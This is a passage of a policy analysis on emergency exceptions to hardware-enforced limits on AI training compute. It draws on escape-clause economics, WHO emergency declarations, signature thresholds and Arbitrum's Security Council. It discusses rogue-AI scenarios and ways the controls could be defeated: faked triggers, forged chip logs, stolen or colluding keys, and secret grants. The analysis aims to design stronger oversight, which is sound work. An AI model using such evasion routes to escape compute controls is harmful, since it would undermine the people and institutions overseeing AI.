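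A training ceiling without exceptions is much less severe than a full stop, as the table shows for four pandemic tasks. The baseline column assumes the small clusters have 16 H100s.

| Task | Ceiling of 10^24 FLOP | Baseline ruleset | Buterin's full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic forecasts | allowed | allowed | on ordinary computers |
| Running an existing AI model | allowed | on small clusters, or anywhere if approved earlier | only on chips outside the scheme |
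| Adapting a model to a million virus genomes | allowed | 13 days on a small cluster | only on chips outside the scheme |
| Training a new model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP | blocked | ten years on a small cluster | only on chips outside the scheme |

The length of the restriction also matters. Buterin has in mind a cut of one or two years, whereas Scher and colleagues expect their limit may have to last for decades. If a severe pandemic had a 2 per cent chance of starting in any given year, the chance of one starting would be about 4 per cent over a two-year cut and 45 per cent over 30 years. A rule without exceptions is therefore easier to defend for a short emergency cut than for a permanent limit, unless nearly all urgent work can continue under the permanent limit.

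With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the main needs left unmet would be a much larger biological model for an unfamiliar virus and a new defensive model for a long conflict. Nobody has shown that either model would change the outcome, so negotiators could reasonably decide to go without them. That decision would probably come under pressure, because a government that believed a forbidden run would save many lives, and had no lawful way to start it, might look for unrestricted chips or leave the agreement.

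Buterin's proposal would still treat everyone equally if all chips fell back to the same baseline ruleset without the weekly signatures, instead of stopping. A hospital could then keep running approved models, and a defence ministry would get only the same permissions. The cut would be less complete, because a rogue AI could also use the small clusters the ruleset allows. The chips would also be harder to build, because they would have to verify the size of their own cluster and recognise approved workloads, whereas Buterin's only have to check whether this week's signatures are valid.

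## How an exception becomes the usual way to defect

A government that asks for extra compute knows far more about its own need than the approvers do. It also has a reason to exaggerate that need, because it benefits from the extra compute even without an emergency, while everyone shares the added risk. Economists have studied the same problem in trade agreements and government budgets, where they call an exception an escape clause. Their models were not designed for AI, but they help explain when governments use an exception for real emergencies and when it becomes the easiest way to cheat.

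### When a claim is worth checking

Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study an overseer who sets a limit for a better-informed party that wants to exceed it. Applied to compute, their model has four quantities:

- *n* is the party's need, the amount of compute that would be best for all parties together. Only the party itself knows *n*.
- *x* is the amount the party actually uses.
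- *b* is its bias. If nobody stopped it, it would use *n* + *b*.
- *c* is the cost of a check that reveals *n*.

In the simplest version, using the wrong amount of compute does harm of (*x* − *n*)²/2. A shortfall then does as much harm as an excess of the same size, and doubling either one makes the harm four times as large.

If checks are impossible, the overseer's best rule, under fairly mild assumptions, is to set a ceiling and let the party choose any amount up to it. If checks are possible and cheap enough, the best rule sets a ceiling but also lets the party ask for a check and receive exactly *n* if its need is large enough. The overseer punishes anyone whose claim proves false, so nobody makes a false claim. Checking everybody is never best, however cheap the checks are.

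For example, suppose a state needs 1, 2 or 6 units of 10^24 FLOP in a given year, with chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and its bias is so strong that it always takes as much as it can get. The ceiling should then equal the average need in the cases that nobody checks.

| Rule | Best ceiling | Expected harm, including checks |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1.8 | 1.08 |
| Check claims of 6 | 1.33 | 0.10 + 0.1*c* |
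| Check claims of 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.4*c* |

Without checks, more than four-fifths of the harm comes from the rare year in which the state needs 6 units and gets 1.8. An escape for that case removes this harm and also allows a lower ceiling in ordinary years. It is the best of the three rules when a check costs between about 0.33 and 9.8. The approvers should also check claims of 2 units if a check costs less than that, and should not check at all if it costs more.

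The result can change if the party wants only somewhat more than it needs. The working-paper version, Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2016), includes a case in which all needs within a range wider than 6*b* are equally likely and the party pays nothing for a check. Once *c* exceeds *b*²/2, a ceiling with an escape is no longer the best rule. If *c* is also below 2*b*²/3, it is better to check only medium-sized claims and let the largest through unchecked.

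Leaving the largest claims unchecked can work when the bias is moderate. Suppose each party wants 1 unit more than it needs (*b* = 1), needs range from 1 to 11, and a check costs 0.6. One rule lets parties use up to 4 units freely, requires a check between 4 and 8, and allows 8 to 10 without one. This rule does better than both a ceiling with an escape and a ceiling without checks. A party that needs 5 units would like 6. Since 4 and 8 are equally far from 6, it gains nothing by claiming to need 8 instead of taking 4, and the overseer avoids checking the largest claims.

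For AI, this rule would leave the most dangerous training runs unchecked, but it is unlikely to be the best rule. A state competing for power would probably take 8 units over 4 whatever it needed, and Halac and Yared show that for a party that always wants more, a ceiling with an escape is best whenever checking is worthwhile. The rule that leaves those runs unchecked also requires the overseer to give some parties more than they need, even after a check has revealed their true need. For instance, a party that needs 6.5 units would get 7. Approvers who sign each grant separately would be unlikely to agree to that. Halac and Yared find that if the overseer cannot commit to such decisions, a ceiling with an escape is again the best rule whenever checking is worthwhile.

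### A higher ceiling leaves less room for escapes

Negotiators can also provide flexibility by setting a higher ceiling. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) compares the two methods for tariffs, which are taxes on imports. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agree on a maximum tariff for each product and may charge less whenever they like. To exceed the maximum, a government must first investigate and show that imports are seriously harming a domestic industry.

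A higher cap leaves fewer occasions for escapes, because fewer needs exceed it. Beshkar and Bond prove that as checking becomes more expensive, the best cap rises or stays the same. In the table above, the cap rises from 1 to 1.33 to 1.8 as checks become more expensive. Better ways to verify emergencies could therefore allow a stricter compute limit.

Governments have relied much more on slack under the cap than on escapes. In 2007, tariffs were below the cap for 54 per cent of the products in Beshkar and Bond's data. Between 1995 and 2010, governments opened safeguard investigations, which fall under the WTO's main escape clause, for only 0.4 per cent of products.

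Slack works best when a country's preferred tariff is close to the one that would be best for everybody. When they are far apart, Beshkar and Bond recommend a low cap with exceptions that must be verified. For compute, a country with few chips could have some slack, while the states with the most chips would face a tight ceiling and need approval to exceed it. Those states would probably also be the approvers, so the rule would be strictest for the governments with the most influence over its wording. Slack is also riskier for AI than for trade, since every party could use it to train more capable models without giving a reason.

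Their model also implies that an exception should require a large need as well as a real one, so approvers should refuse some genuine claims. A government can gain from an exception even when the benefit to everyone is too small to justify the check. In the three-level example, suppose a check costs 1. A state that really needs 2 units would ask for an exception, but holding it to the ceiling of 1.33 does only 0.22 of harm.

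### An escape must cost something

Rosendorff and Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) models an escape clause that governments can use whenever they are willing to pay a penalty. Two countries first negotiate the penalty, then set their trade policies each year under unpredictable political pressure to protect domestic industry. A government that gives in to the pressure can pay the penalty, break the rules temporarily and then return to cooperation without facing retaliation.

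If the penalty is too low, governments use the escape all the time and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement instead. Suppose exceeding a compute limit is worth 2 to a government in an ordinary year and 10 in an emergency, while leaving the agreement would lose it cooperation worth 8. The government would exceed the limit every year if the penalty were below 2, and in an emergency it would leave rather than accept a penalty above 8. Only a penalty between 2 and 8 confines the escape to emergencies and keeps the government in the agreement.

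Because checks can fail, there must also be a penalty for false claims that are caught. If one false claim in ten succeeds and a refused claim carries no penalty, a dishonest government gains by trying every time. If a successful false claim is worth 10 units, a penalty of just over 1.1 units for each failed attempt would remove the incentive.

When several exceptions are available, governments choose the one that demands the least of them. Bown (2002) notes that between 1987 and 1994 they used the trade system's general escape clause to impose only 18 protective measures. In the same period they imposed more than 700 antidumping measures, which are extra duties on goods that a foreign company is accused of selling at unfairly low prices. The escape clause required a government to compensate the exporting countries, but antidumping rules did not, because the government claimed that the exporter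 had behaved unfairly.

An agreement on compute could have the same weakness if it contained both an emergency exception and a defensive one. A government that asks for more compute to deal with a pandemic admits that it wants a favour, and the others can reasonably demand something in return, whereas a government that accuses a rival of cheating presents itself as the victim. If governments could use the defensive exception without giving anything up, they would probably accuse a rival in most of their requests for more compute.

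Limiting how soon a government can reuse an escape clause can also give it a reason to save the clause for a serious need. Bagwell and Staiger (2005) examine a WTO rule under which a government that has used the escape clause for an industry cannot use it for that industry again until an equally long period has passed. They find that such a restriction can make the negotiating governments better off on average.

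The strength of that reason depends on the length of the wait. Suppose the values are again 2 and 10, an emergency occurs in one year out of ten, and there is no other penalty. If each one-year use bars the government from using the exception for one more year, it still gains most by using the exception whenever it can, which is every second year. Saving the exception for emergencies is better only if the wait is longer than two and a half years. But a three-year wait leaves a 27 per cent chance that another real emergency will occur before the government can use the exception again.

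An agreement could also have no escape clause and leave governments to break the limit and accept the consequences. Halac and Yared (2019), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, study governments that outsiders can penalise but not stop. Under some assumptions about how likely different spending needs are, the best rule is a limit with the largest available penalty for any violation. Governments with very large needs should break this limit only if the available penalties are weak and such needs are rare. Governments can choose to break the limit only under an agreement that verifies compliance without enforcing it.

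### How a head start makes defection pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simpler model to study whether rivals would keep an agreement on AI. Each of two cooperating states decides whether to break the limit secretly, and discovery leads to an open race. Cooperation is worth 1 to each state, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Three other numbers determine the outcome:

- *V* is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for cooperation.
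- *s* is the chance that the race does not end in catastrophe.
- *w* is the chance that the state that breaks the limit first wins the race.

The agreement is stable if breaking it is worth less than keeping it:

*V* × *s* × *w* < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for *V* and 0.9 for *s* as an example. If *w* is 0.6, breaking the limit is worth 0.81 and the agreement is stable. If *w* is 0.8, breaking it is worth 1.08 and each state does better by cheating. The agreement becomes unstable when *w* rises above about 0.74.

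These figures are illustrative. Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 as a compromise between states that value every extra resource equally and states that mostly want to keep what they have. They based the 10 per cent risk of catastrophe partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 per cent or more. If winning were worth 2, the agreement would already be unstable at a *w* of 0.56.

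Rapid detection keeps *w* low because the other state can respond before the cheater gets far ahead. An exception can raise *w* even if the state using it breaks no rules. Suppose a state trains a general-purpose model with ten times the permitted compute to fight a rogue AI. If efficiency triples each year, its rivals would need about two years to produce an equally capable model under the old limit. When the emergency ends, the state has a lead it might never have gained by cheating in secret. If that lead has raised its *w* from 0.6 to 0.8, the state now expects to gain more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. It may have asked for the exception in good faith and only later realized that it could profit from its lead.

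The rival can foresee this and might break the limit first. Before the exception takes effect, breaking the limit is worth 0.81 to the rival. If it waits and the leading state then defects with a *w* of 0.8, the rival has a 20 per cent chance of winning and can expect only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.27. Let *z* be the chance that the leading state will defect after using the exception. Waiting is then worth

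(1 − *z*) × 1 + *z* × 0.27

which is less than 0.81 if *z* is above about 26 per cent. An exception could therefore end the agreement before anybody has abused it, if the rival thinks there is more than about a one in four chance that the other state will exploit its lead.

Nobody has measured how much a given amount of compute changes the chance of winning such a race. Training a protein model with twice the permitted compute would probably change it very little, while training a general-purpose model with a hundred times the limit could change it a lot, so the purpose of a grant matters as much as its size.

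The model also leaves out some reasons to defect. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by people to destruction by AI. If losing the race were worth 0.2 instead of 0, the agreement would become unstable at a *w* of about 0.70. They also misstate the risk of catastrophe above which no chance of winning makes defection worthwhile. They give it as 1/*V*, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/*V*, which is one third rather than two thirds for a *V* of 1.5.

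### A test for having an exception at all

Negotiators can compare what an exception would save with what it would put at risk. Let *e* be the chance in any year of a real need that the exception would meet, and *L* the loss it would avoid. Without the exception, the parties can expect to lose *e* × *L* a year from such needs. Let *a* be the amount by which the exception raises the yearly chance that the agreement collapses, and *K* the cost of a collapse. The exception is worth having only if

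*e* × *L* > *a* × *K*

If the yearly chance of a severe pandemic is 2 per cent, as before, and a training run above the limit would greatly improve the response to one pandemic in ten, then *e* is 0.2 per cent. If the loss from a collapse would be 20 times the loss avoided, the exception passes the test only if it adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of collapse, or one chance in 10,000. If the loss from a collapse would be five times the loss avoided, the threshold rises to 0.04 points. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a small added risk can outweigh a real benefit when the need is rare and the agreement is valuable.

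However, refusing an exception can also cause a collapse, because a government with an urgent need may leave. If one severe pandemic in twenty would drive a major state out of an agreement without an exception, that adds 0.1 points to the yearly risk of collapse. To calculate *a*, we subtract this figure from the risk that misuse of the exception would add. If misuse would add 0.08 points, *a* is negative, and the exception is worth having even if it saves few lives. If misuse would add 0.3 points, *a* is 0.2 points, the same as *e*, and the exception is worth having only if the loss it avoids is greater than the loss from a collapse.

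A narrow exception with good checks is much easier to justify than a broad one because it keeps the risk of misuse low while still giving governments a reason to stay in the agreement. A defensive exception that provides general AI capability is harder to justify. It may meet a more serious need, but it also creates the kind of head start that makes defection worthwhile.

The test assumes that the parties would have an agreement either way. Rosendorff and Milner argue that many trade agreements would have been politically impossible without escape clauses, although they note that some arms control agreements, such as those from the US-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, have none. If a major state refused to sign a compute limit without an exception, negotiators would have to weigh a limit that has an exception against no limit. Even a fairly risky exception might then be acceptable.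 States know this and may threaten to stay out when they would sign a limit without an exception.

### Where AI differs from trade

The return to cooperation in Rosendorff and Milner's model is realistic for a tariff, which mostly stops having an effect once the government removes it. But a forbidden AI model still exists after the exception ends, and its owner can copy it or use it to develop others.

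This may leave no penalty that deters misuse. In the earlier example, exceeding the limit in an ordinary year was worth 2, so a penalty just above 2 was enough. If the resulting model stays equally useful for three years, it is worth 6, so the penalty must exceed 6. If it stays useful for five years, it is worth 10, and a government would rather leave the agreement and lose 8 than accept a penalty above 10. Requiring the state to delete the model would lower the necessary penalty again, but only if the other parties could verify that no copies remained.

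A single training run under the exception might also give a state a lasting advantage over all its rivals. A ban on using the exception the next year would then hardly matter to that state, because penalties and waiting periods deter a government only if it expects to need the others' cooperation in future. Trade agreements rarely face this problem, since no single tariff lets a country dominate the rest.

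Checking would also be harder in practice than it is in the models. Halac and Yared assume that a check always reveals the truth, and their calculations don't account for delay. In a fast-moving emergency, *c* should include the harm done while approvers examine the evidence, which could be far larger than the cost of the investigation itself. Halac and Yared expect their main result to hold if checks are slightly inaccurate, but very inaccurate checks would be little more than a waste of money. After the attack on Hugging Face, it took days to establish whose AI agents were responsible. A check on a defensive claim in the first days of a similar attack might therefore be worth very little, while a check on a pandemic claim could draw on patients, virus samples and laboratories in many countries.

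In all these models, the need arises without the party causing it. If a government or a rogue AI staged the emergency, the approvers would have to find out who caused it before the run began, because a later penalty would not take away the trained model.

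## Who may declare an emergency and unlock the chips

A request for extra compute requires two decisions: whether the emergency is real, and whether to sign the file that makes the chips accept a larger run. A chip can check only the signature, so if an agreement specifies who signs but not who judges the emergency, the key holders end up making both decisions.

The parties could let the government that wants the compute decide whether there is an emergency, or they could give that decision to an outside body. They could also tie the exception to a measurable event, which leaves less to judge. Governments have long judged their own emergencies under trade law, while an outside body has long declared them under health law.

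### When a government judges its own emergency

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, now part of World Trade Organization law, is a security exception. It lets a government break its trade commitments by taking any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States and Russia have both argued that the words "which it considers" let each government alone decide whether the exception applies to its action.

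Governments used the Article XXI security exception sparingly for about 70 years, though some uses were hard to justify. In 1975 Sweden restricted shoe imports, arguing that it needed factories that could make boots in wartime. The United States relied on the exception for its 1985 embargo against Nicaragua, and it accepted a panel of trade judges only on the condition that they not examine whether its security claim was valid. Governments probably held back more from fear of imitation than because of the clause's wording, since any government that abused it gave the others a precedent.

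A panel first ruled on the meaning of the clause in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that no panel could review a security measure. The panel disagreed and decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It defined an emergency as armed conflict (open or latent), heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It held that ordinary political and economic disputes do not count. A government may define its own essential interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must have at least a plausible connection with those interests. Russia passed this test because of its conflict with Ukraine since 2014.

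The panel also considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency, so Russia could rely on a conflict in which it was involved. A compute exception with the same wording would let a government unlock its chips by provoking or staging an emergency. The trigger should therefore exclude any emergency that the applicant caused.

In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, including on military allies, and defended them as a security measure. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against it in four cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, finding no war or comparable emergency that could justify the tariffs. The American government said that the WTO had no authority to review national security decisions, and it kept the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body. The rulings never took effect because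 the Appellate Body had been unable to hear cases since 2019, as the United States was blocking the appointment of new judges.

A self-judging clause would do more damage to an agreement that chips enforce. Each government would need a key to unlock its own chips, and the chips could then no longer enforce the agreement against it. Reviewing the emergency claim afterwards would not help much, because a forbidden training run can finish in a month and the steel rulings came more than four years after the tariffs.

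### When an outside body declares it

Under the International Health Regulations, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) alone decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that could spread to other countries and may need a coordinated response. The director-general must first consult the country concerned and a committee of outside experts, but does not have to follow their advice. In July 2022 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the fifteen committee members who gave a view were against it.

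Amendments in force since September 2025 add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It covers only infectious diseases that are, or are at high risk of, spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption.

The time these declarations take varies a great deal:

| Outbreak | Reported | Emergency declared | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
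| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |

Slow investigation explains only part of the delay. During the Congolese outbreak the committee met three times and advised against a declaration each time, mostly because the disease had not spread widely abroad. That advice was reasonable under the regulations, but a laboratory that wants to design a vaccine needs to know whether a virus is dangerous before it crosses borders. A "pandemic emergency" would probably be declared even later.

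Tying a compute exception to the WHO also has a political problem. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left the organisation in January 2026. It has the most advanced AI chips, so it would almost certainly be an approver, and it might refuse to act on a declaration by a body it had left.

No equivalent of the WHO exists for a rogue AI. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) studied the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. They conclude that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions and monitoring. They want AI safety institutes to have a formal mandate for crisis response, and governments to define in advance the conditions that trigger special powers. They also expect opponents of cooperation to find it harder to use their vetoes in a crisis. That would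 make it easier to approve a justified exception, but also one based on a false claim.

### Triggers that anyone can measure

A measurable trigger can be faster than a committee. Suppose the exception opened once laboratories had confirmed infections with a previously unknown virus in three countries. The coronavirus met this condition by 16 January 2020, after cases in China, Thailand and Japan. The WHO declared an emergency two weeks later.

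The same rule would have unlocked the chips for MERS, a related virus that laboratories identified in 2012 and soon found in several countries. The WHO's committee met ten times over MERS and never recommended declaring an emergency. A stricter rule, such as one requiring sustained spread between people in three countries, would have excluded MERS, but COVID-19 would have taken longer to meet it.

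A party that wants the exception may be able to produce the event that triggers it. For example, if the agreed sign of a breach is that 1,000 chips fail to prove which ruleset they are running, an owner could fake a breach by unplugging its own chips. Confirmed infections in three countries would be a much harder trigger to fake, because health officials in all three would have to make the same false report. Measurable triggers are therefore safest when the people measuring them gain nothing from the exception.

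### What chip records could prove

To show that an AI system has gone rogue, investigators must establish which model acted, where it ran, and that its operators neither wanted its actions nor could readily stop them. Chips could supply part of that evidence. Petrie and Aarne describe a system that takes snapshots of a chip's memory at random moments and stores a hash of each one in the hardware. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. After an incident, the owner hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that account for the changes between them. An owner who invented a different history would be caught because its hashes would not match the stored ones.

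The logs could stay on the owner's premises until an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing a chip's operations takes about 10 kilobytes a second, so a 30-day record would fill only 26 gigabytes per chip. They also suggest that regulators might see logs only after a set delay, so that companies need not fear losing trade secrets. An emergency clause would have to waive that delay.

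Such records could have shortened the search for the attacker in July 2026. Investigators could have matched records from the machines running the model to Hugging Face's detailed log of what the attacker did, though they would still have had to know whose records to ask for. Proof that the operators did not intend what a chip computed has to come from their instructions and their own behaviour, because the chip's record shows only the computation.

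The records are least useful against an opponent who has prepared. A rogue AI on older chips leaves no signed log, and a state that has defeated the guarantee processor can forge one. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government claims that chips it has moved to a secret data centre were lost in transit. Chips do sometimes get lost, so missing records justify an inspection but do not prove a breach. The approvers should want at least two kinds of evidence that the applicant does not control, such as the victim's logs and the chip owner's records.

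### Why most claims may be false

Good evidence matters because real emergencies are rare. Suppose an emergency occurs in 5 per cent of years, and the state always requests the exception when one does. In each of the other years, there is a 20 per cent chance that the state makes a false claim. Over 100 years, the approvers would receive on average 5 true claims and 19 false ones, so only about 21 per cent of claims would be true.

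Suppose the approvers then introduce a check that accepts every true claim and rejects nine in ten false ones. They would accept 5 true claims and 1.9 false ones, so only 72 per cent of the accepted claims would be true. If penalties also reduced the chance of a false claim in an ordinary year from 20 to 5 per cent, that share would rise to 91 per cent.

Nobody knows the real rates. The 20 per cent is a guess about how governments would behave under a treaty that doesn't exist. A government with a long record of honest claims would deserve more trust. But the rarer the emergency, the more the approvers depend on the check. If a rogue AI that justified an exception appeared in only 1 per cent of years, and false claims stayed as common as before, fewer than 5 per cent of claims would be true.

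### How many signatures to require

In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, the chips accept an unlock file once any *k* of the *n* approvers have signed it. A low *k* makes it easier to respond to a real emergency, but also easier to unlock the chips by claiming a false one.

Suppose there are five approvers. In an emergency each is reachable with a probability of 0.9 and signs if the claim is true. If the claim is false, each is willing to sign anyway with a probability of 0.1, because of an error, a bribe or a political favour. If the approvers are independent of each other, the chance that at least *k* of them qualify is

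P(at least *k*) = Σ C(5, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(5 − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to 5

where *p* is 0.9 for a true claim and 0.1 for a false one, and C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* approvers out of five. The last column of the table shows what happens if three of the five are allies who always decide the same way about a false claim.

| Signatures needed | True claim opens the limit | False claim opens it | False claim opens it, three allies |
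|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.95% | 8.1% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.05% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Requiring three signatures seems a good compromise if the approvers are independent. Requiring unanimity would block four in ten true claims because someone is out of reach. But three allied governments that share intelligence and follow the same leader effectively act as one approver. A three-signature rule would then unlock the chips for one in ten false claims, about twelve times as many as if the approvers were independent. Rivals' judgements could also stop being independent if they all relied on the same forged report or on the same AI system to assess it.

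If the applicant is also an approver, it can sign its own request. Under the three-signature rule, a false claim then needs only two of the other four signatures, which raises its chance of success from 0.9 to 5.2 per cent. The agreement should therefore count only signatures from parties other than the applicant. If it requires three of those four, a false claim succeeds 0.4 per cent of the time, and a true one lifts the limit on the first attempt 95 per cent of the time.

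The chips could use different thresholds for different updates. Petrie and Aarne note that different updates could require different signers, and that an update could depend on further conditions. A permanent change to the limit could require every approver's signature, while a grant for one training run could require three. The chips could also require a health body's signature before accepting a pandemic grant, so that the grant depended on that body's judgement about the trigger. That would protect against careless approvers, but if the health body were unreachable or refused to sign, governments could not lift the limit, however many of them agreed.

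### Hostages, secret permissions and stolen keys

If a decision needs *k* of *n* votes, any group with *n* − *k* + 1 votes can block it. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one vote too few.) Under a four-out-of-five rule, two approvers can block a decision, and under unanimity one can. Approvers who can block a decision could withhold their signatures until they got something in return.

The separate vote to extend an expiring ruleset reduces this risk because it needs fewer signatures. But as Aarne and Petrie point out, if an extension needs signatures from two of three approvers, any two can still threaten to refuse unless the third meets their demands. Requiring only one signature removes this threat. However, if all three agreed on stricter rules after new evidence of danger, one of them could then secretly sign an extension of the old rules for its own data centres.

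A request for an exception gives the blocker even more leverage, because the applicant is short of time. In a pandemic, an approver might demand a share of the vaccine doses or a copy of the model. Aarne and Petrie mention the argument that such leverage could force a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or better safety. A demand for doses could be fair, but handing over a copy of the model would spread the dangerous capability further. The parties could avoid much of this bargaining if the agreement fixed in advance what an applicant must give the others.

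A low signature threshold makes it easier to grant permissions in secret. If any three of five approvers can authorize a large run, three allies could sign one for themselves, and the chips would accept it without the other two knowing. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a tamper-proof device that numbers everything it signs. The device could then refuse to sign conflicting rulesets, though they leave the details to further research. Gaps in the numbering would also reveal a hidden grant if the approvers had to show each other their records. Buterin's idea of having chips require proof that the signatures have appeared on a public record would expose such grants more directly.

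A thief with an approver's key can sign without the approver's knowledge. If three of the five governments must sign, the thief needs three keys, which is much harder than stealing one. But if all five store their keys in the same type of device, a single flaw could expose them all. Using different designs from different countries would reduce this risk.

Losing a key can be as bad as having it stolen. The manufacturer loads the approvers' public keys during assembly, so replacing one later takes an update signed by the approvers. If all of them must sign, an approver that has lost its key cannot sign the update to replace it. The parties would need a second key in safe storage, or a rule that lets fewer approvers authorize a replacement.

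### Emergency keys in use

Arbitrum, a cryptocurrency network that runs on top of Ethereum, has used emergency keys for several years. Holders of its ARB token, who together form the ArbitrumDAO, vote on changes to the software. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, a change typically takes at least 42 days. An attacker can exploit a flaw much sooner, so the constitution also allows any nine members of an elected twelve-member Security Council to change the software immediately.

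The council may use this power only in "a true security emergency", for example when a critical flaw threatens the network's integrity or availability. Afterwards it must publish a full report explaining its reasons. Nine signatures are also enough for routine changes, but these take effect only after a waiting period, so that users who object can withdraw their money first. The routine threshold used to be lower, and ChainSecurity, which audited the code for the change, describes a proposal to raise it from seven signatures to nine. The token holders can restrict the council's powers or abolish it.

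Arbitrum's rules address several weaknesses of signature schemes. They recommend that no more than three members have ties to the same organisation, because four members acting together could block every decision. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members* asks members to keep their key on a device they use for nothing else, live in different time zones, be reachable in an emergency and take part in drills.

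With the same probabilities as before, at least nine of twelve members would be reachable 97.4 per cent of the time, and a false claim would succeed about once in six million attempts. On these assumptions, both figures are better than those for four of five governments. The group can act with three members absent, but a false claim succeeds only if at least nine members make the same mistake. This advantage depends entirely on the members being independent of each other, however, and twelve governments would probably form two or three blocs.

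The council has acted quickly. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) reports that on 13 October 2025, at 12:23 in the afternoon, the council learned of a bug that could have made copies of the network's records diverge. Eleven of the twelve members were available to join an emergency call, and the correction took effect at 2:30. Signing was the fastest part of a later case. The council heard of a flaw in the voting system on 22 May 2026 and corrected it almost three days later, but only 40 minutes passed between completing the file and executing it, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) of 24 May.

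An earlier case took a week. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024) describes two flaws that could have stopped the network. Members received the corrected code and an outside audit on 21 September 2024, and enough had signed by the following evening. They then chose to wait three days so that the people who run the network's computers could prepare. Governments that approve a training run would similarly need time to read the evidence, however fast their keys worked.

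The council has been less disciplined about what counts as an emergency. The flaw it acted on in May was hardly critical. The Foundation itself said that no money was at risk and that the council could have reversed the damage. Any attack would also have waited in a seven-day queue, where the council could have stopped it. Acting early was still sensible, because an ordinary vote takes six times as long as the queue.

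On 21 April 2026 the council went beyond repairing software and froze 30,766 ether, worth roughly $70 million, held on Arbitrum by a thief who had stolen from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO. It did this by briefly changing the software so that it could send a transaction in the thief's name. Most commenters replying to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) approved of the freeze, but several objected that the council had no published criteria for using such a power. One pointed out that nine people had just shown they could impersonate any address that dealt with Arbitrum through Ethereum.

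The council acted again in early October 2026, stopping new programs from starting on one part of the network because AI tools were making attacks more sophisticated. Asianet Newsable's *Arbitrum’s ARB Extends Weekly Slide After Security Council Takes Emergency Action* reports that the Foundation had found no flaw that would let anyone steal users' money. On 30 October the council froze more stolen assets, this time from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

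These freezes also involved people who held no keys. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* reports that an American court order was blocking the release of the ether frozen in April when token holders first voted on it in May. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* describes a similar injunction from a court in Abu Dhabi over the October assets. The holders of a treaty's keys would also be subject to national laws, and a government could order a signer on its territory to sign or to refuse.

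Arbitrum's council has an easier job than the approvers of a compute exception would have. Its members can test a software flaw themselves, and all of them want the network to survive. The approvers would have to judge a distant outbreak or a disputed attack, and some would gain if a rival's genuine request failed. Yet even Arbitrum's council went from fixing its own software to seizing a thief's money without first publishing a rule for when it may seize funds.

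### Choosing a rule for a pandemic and for a rogue AI

In the pandemic example, a WHO declaration should be enough to meet the trigger for the laboratories' run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It should not be required, because a declaration can take months and one important approver has left the WHO. The trigger could also be met when laboratories in three countries have confirmed infections with a previously unknown virus. Signatures from two of the four approvers other than the applicant's government would then unlock one run. With the probabilities given earlier, a true claim would unlock the run 99.6 per cent of the time and a false claim 5.2 per cent of the time.

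That error rate is tolerable because the signers see only claims that have already met a hard-to-fake trigger, and because a mistake releases one specialised model. Under this rule in 2020, the laboratories could have met the trigger on 16 January, collected the signatures in two days and finished their 30-day run on 17 February. If they had started from the WHO's declaration, with the same two days for signatures, they would have finished on 2 March. Moderna shipped its first trial batch between those dates, but it had settled on the vaccine's design in January, so the faster trigger would have mattered mainly for later designs. If gaining two weeks matters so little, negotiators who distrust the measurable trigger could drop it.

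A defensive exception needs a stricter rule, because real cases are likely to be rarer and a mistake could release a model with general capabilities. No government should be able to declare on its own that the conditions for the exception have been met. A standing technical body would first have to confirm, from the victim's logs and the chip owner's records, that an AI system was acting against its operators' intentions and that the operators could not stop it. Three of the four approvers other than the applicant would then have to sign.

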